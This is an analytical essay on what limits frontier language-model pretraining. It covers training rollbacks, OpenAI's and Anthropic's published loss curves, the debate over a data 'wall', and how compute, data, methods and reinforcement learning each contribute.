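The largest K2-Horizon run lost at least 17,000 steps to rollbacks, or almost 4 per cent of its length. Each of the 40 rollbacks discarded more than 250 steps, and the longest in each of the two phases discarded 4,217 and 3,761 steps. The true loss is higher because most rollbacks were probably longer than 250 steps and the team also restarted many times from the latest checkpoint.

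The financial cost would be modest. Huang, Wang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figures of 2.788 million GPU-hours and $5.6 million in rental costs for training V3. Wasting 4 per cent of those hours would cost about $220,000.

The effect on the model would be small too. At Gopher's compute budget, the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that losing 4 per cent of the compute raises the loss by about 0.001. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens of a model like Chinchilla lowers the loss by about 0.017. Instability would have to waste more than two fifths of the compute to raise the loss by that much. By this measure, stability was not the main limit on any run in the table that lost only a few per cent of its compute, though it would be for a run that diverged and never recovered.

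Cautious settings may reduce training efficiency more than rollbacks do, but the effect is harder to measure because the comparison requires a stable run with bolder settings. Without QK-Clip, for example, Moonshot might have had to return to AdamW and give up Muon's better use of data. Even ordinary settings can affect the loss more than a few discarded steps. In the K2 Team's small experiments, halving the batch size changed the validation loss by between −1.1 and +0.1 per cent, while losing 4 per cent of the compute would raise the predicted loss by less than 0.1 per cent.

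## What do frontier training records show about which limit binds?

The companies with the strongest models rarely publish training logs like the K2 Team's, and they keep their parameter and token counts secret, so outsiders can't repeat the Gopher calculation for a recent frontier model. But in late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published pretraining loss curves for their successive models. These curves help test the belief, which spread in 2024 and 2025, that progress in pretraining had stalled because developers were running out of text.

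### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki released OpenAI's measurements on 22 November 2026, alongside a proposal that developers agree on loss levels they won't go below until they can monitor their models better. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own source code kept out of training. The table combines values from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news article, with comparisons that Don't Worry About the Vase draws from OpenAI's chart.

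| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | similar to GPT-5.5 | – |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | little different from GPT-4 | – |
| Current models in late 2026 | below 0.8 | below 2.2 |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 |

These losses are far below the floor of about 1.8 in the refitted Chinchilla formula because code is much more predictable than web text.

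The loss began to fall much faster with GPT-5.3, in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, plotted the loss against release dates and fitted two straight lines. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

GPT-4.5 already had about the same loss in February 2025 as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, but OpenAI then went back to base models with a higher loss. A line through the lowest loss reached by each date would therefore start falling earlier and bend less sharply in 2026.

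On 4 December, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes a curve showing that the loss of its models also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead author of the 2020 scaling study. Each company uses its own test data, so the two sets of loss values aren't directly comparable. The second curve makes it less likely that falling loss is peculiar to OpenAI's code, but it doesn't show how many parameters or tokens either company used.

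### Could the change be a measurement artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges its test sample is small and may not have corrected for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o.

The change of tokenizer is more likely to have hidden progress than to have exaggerated it. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, a later model with GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token would have a loss of about 0.865 per old token. It would be better than GPT-4, but the chart would show no change. A tokenizer change could explain the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI had switched again, to a tokenizer with shorter tokens.

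A small sample is also unlikely to explain the result. Every model predicts the same tokens, so an unusually easy or hard sample affects them all similarly. It could shift individual points but probably would not produce a steady fall over several models.

Ord's other objection is that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a code test without making them better at everything else. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) offers some evidence on this from the base models of 19 open reasoning models, which it measured on code, web text and miscellaneous documents, all published after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice between them hardly affected the results. OpenAI's models could still differ, and nobody outside the company can run the same test on them.

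OpenAI also chose this measure before seeing the results for 2026. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary of a discussion among OpenAI staff, loss on held-out internal code was already the team's core metric for GPT-4.5. The fall in 2026 is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

### The supposed pretraining wall

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It cited a shortage of new high-quality text as one reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that "there is no wall". A month later, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, told a machine learning conference that pretraining in its familiar form would end, because compute was growing but the supply of internet data was not.

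The Wall Street Journal reported that same December that OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs for Orion and that these had disappointed its researchers. OpenAI never confirmed that account, but it did confirm that Orion became GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025 and described at the time as its largest model.

Members of the GPT-4.5 team confirmed some of the difficulties in a recorded discussion that April. They described about two years of work and many unexpected failures, several of which they traced to one bug in a widely used software library. They also said that data had become a tighter limit than compute for parts of the work. This is the most direct statement from a frontier developer that data was limiting one of its models, but they gave no figures.

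Later reports are harder to assess. In a series of forum posts, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. In late 2025, The Information described an OpenAI model codenamed Shallotpeat. Some online commentators speculated that it was a second attempt after a pretraining run that may have failed completely.

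By then, Sutskever was describing 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to a new age of research. TheSequence, a newsletter, finds this hard to reconcile with the frontier models of 2026, which still use familiar transformer designs, often with mixtures of experts. Raschka had argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was still improving and that reinforcement learning was just getting more attention.

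OpenAI's curve supports the observation that its base models had stopped improving much, but it supports the proposed explanation, a shortage of text, less well. At the height of the debate, GPT-4.5 showed that a lower loss was possible. The loss then fell quickly in 2026, although the stock of web text grows by only about 3 per cent a year. If a shortage of text had stopped progress in 2025, the shortage should have been at least as serious a year later, unless OpenAI found new data or learned to use its existing data better.

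### Many changes could produce the same fall

Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, different changes can produce the same loss, so the loss alone is little evidence of its cause. The formula's constants don't apply to OpenAI's code, but its exponents give a rough idea of the changes needed. If the lowest achievable loss on this code is 0.5 and GPT-4 had the best split between parameters and tokens for its compute, the changes in any one row of the table would lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76.

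| What changes | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens together | 3.7 times | 3.5 times | 13 times |
| Parameters only | 36 times | unchanged | 36 times |
| Tokens only | unchanged | 45 times | 45 times |
| Training methods only | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

In the last row, the new methods would have to be as effective as 13 times more compute. These multiples depend heavily on the floor, which is a guess. The first row would need 5 times the compute with a floor of 0.3 and 41 times with a floor of 0.6. KIberblick reports that Pachocki acknowledges nobody knows how low the loss can go.

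Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the models lay close to a single smooth curve, compute would explain most of the fall, but if the newer ones lay well below it, better data or methods would have to explain the rest. OpenAI would also have to publish parameter and token counts before anyone could calculate whether size or data limited a particular model.

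### Larger models and more compute

GPT-4.5 is the best public evidence that size mattered. Don't Worry About the Vase attributes its unusually low loss to its being larger than its contemporaries. OpenAI's launch prices per million input tokens fit this explanation, at $30 for GPT-4, $75 for GPT-4.5 and $1.25 for GPT-5. Prices also reflect faster chips, more efficient software and competition, so we can't infer any of these models' sizes from them. But GPT-5's low price suggests OpenAI wanted its main models to be cheap to run.

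On this reading, the plateau was partly deliberate. OpenAI may have used its progress to reach GPT-4's loss with much less computation per answer, which would not appear as progress on a chart of loss against time. Parameter count would then be the limit on those models, as it was for Llama 3 8B, because OpenAI chose to keep them small.

The curve also suggests that OpenAI did not turn growing compute into lower loss at the usual rate. If each new base model had followed the fourfold annual growth in pretraining compute, the loss would have been about 0.71 by GPT-5.2 under the table's assumptions, but it was close to 0.91. Either OpenAI used the extra compute for something else, or its larger runs didn't work as well as expected.

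More compute became available around the time the loss began to fall. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum post, predicted that training compute would keep growing until 2026, when developers would complete the first data centre sites to supply a gigawatt to a single AI company. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is one example. Larger training runs are therefore a plausible cause of the fall, but nobody has published which models used these sites or for how long.

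### More or better data

OpenAI could also have trained on more text, selected it better or generated more of it. This is plausible because data improvements gave a larger efficiency gain than model recipes in Patel and Han's small experiments. It would also fit the GPT-4.5 team's remark about data, since a company that finds that data is its tightest limit has good reason to work on it.

The curve can't distinguish these possibilities from one another or from the effect of a larger model. It doesn't show that the 2026 models used more data than GPT-4.5. It also doesn't rule out data as their main limit, because a run can reach a record low loss and still be short of text.

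### Solved training problems and better methods

gw thinks that OpenAI had saved up two years of research that it couldn't use until it fixed its pretraining problems. The evidence is a description by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart.

Once its problems were solved, OpenAI could have applied all this research and scaled up quickly, because its supply of chips had kept growing in the meantime. Large pretraining runs are thought to take three or four months, which would fit within the five or six months that gw estimates between Spud and GPT-6.2. This would explain the acceleration without assuming that AI systems helped with the research. gw considers this the default explanation but doesn't claim it is certain.

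If this account is right, training methods were OpenAI's limiting factor for much of 2024 and 2025. More parameters or text would have helped little until engineers found the problem. But the public accounts don't establish that the problem was instability. Software bugs, poor settings or a flawed data mix could also have ruined a run without causing the loss spikes that the K2 Team and DeepSeek reported.

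OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research and "big bets" on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't separate their effects. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, mentions a report that the model is a looped transformer. Such a model passes each token through the same layers several times, which adds computation but not parameters. If the report is correct, parameter count would be a poor guide to how far OpenAI scaled this model, and the 6ND rule would understate its training compute.

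The gains from new methods are also hard to separate from the gains from extra compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a developer adopts the method and scales up at the same time, the gain depends on both, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

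### Research that makes larger runs possible

Patel and Han think that much of model research has helped by removing obstacles that would otherwise make more compute useless. As models, clusters and training runs grow, gradients explode or vanish, chips run out of memory, and communication between chips becomes too slow. Their examples of such research include mixtures of experts, better placement of normalisation layers and FlashAttention.

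Millidge's *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) argues that clean scaling laws appear only after researchers have removed every bottleneck that would stop a model from improving. These bottlenecks can include scarce or overly simple data, a poor optimiser, accumulated rounding errors, bugs in the code, and an architecture that prevents the model from using more compute.

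A companion essay, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), compares training to taking a picture through a telescope. A wider aperture or a longer exposure improves the picture only if enough light arrives, the instrument adds little noise, and something records the image.

A flat loss curve doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of data, since a bug or a bad learning rate can flatten it too. The scaling formulas can't predict how hard such problems will be to remove at the next scale. Millidge's list is too broad, since it could fit almost any disappointing run. Showing which bottleneck held OpenAI back would take experiments that change one thing at a time, and OpenAI hasn't published any for these models.

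### Higher capability at the same loss

OpenAI's finished products improved rapidly while the loss of their base models hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. These scores appear to come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150 on that index.

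Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. OpenAI (2025) reported in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* that it used ten times as much compute for this training as before and let the model reason for longer before answering, and that performance was still clearly improving.

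The effect also appears in wider trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models jumped suddenly in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. Those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. The fourth, which tests unusual machine learning tasks under tight restrictions, showed no acceleration.

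In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's capability trend became about twice as steep in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. This may be because Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning later. At OpenAI, at least, progress sped up more than a year before pretraining loss started to fall quickly.

Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve without any change in pretraining loss. Across 19 open models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so the gain at fixed loss was equal to 52 per cent of theirs, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. The result may not carry over to OpenAI or Anthropic, especially if a limit on pretraining led them to work more on other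 methods. Lorica notes that Anthropic expects a limit on loss to have this effect.

Capability can therefore keep improving when pretraining reaches a limit, though it still depends partly on pretraining. Kaplan writes that the loss can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Raschka argues that pretraining supplies knowledge that later training teaches the model to use.

Reinforcement learning may have contributed to the plateau in loss. A model generates huge amounts of text during this training, and a reasoning model generates more text in every answer, so a small base model saves compute in both training and use. Patel and Han write that frontier developers therefore over-train by up to 100 times compared with the Chinchilla ratio.
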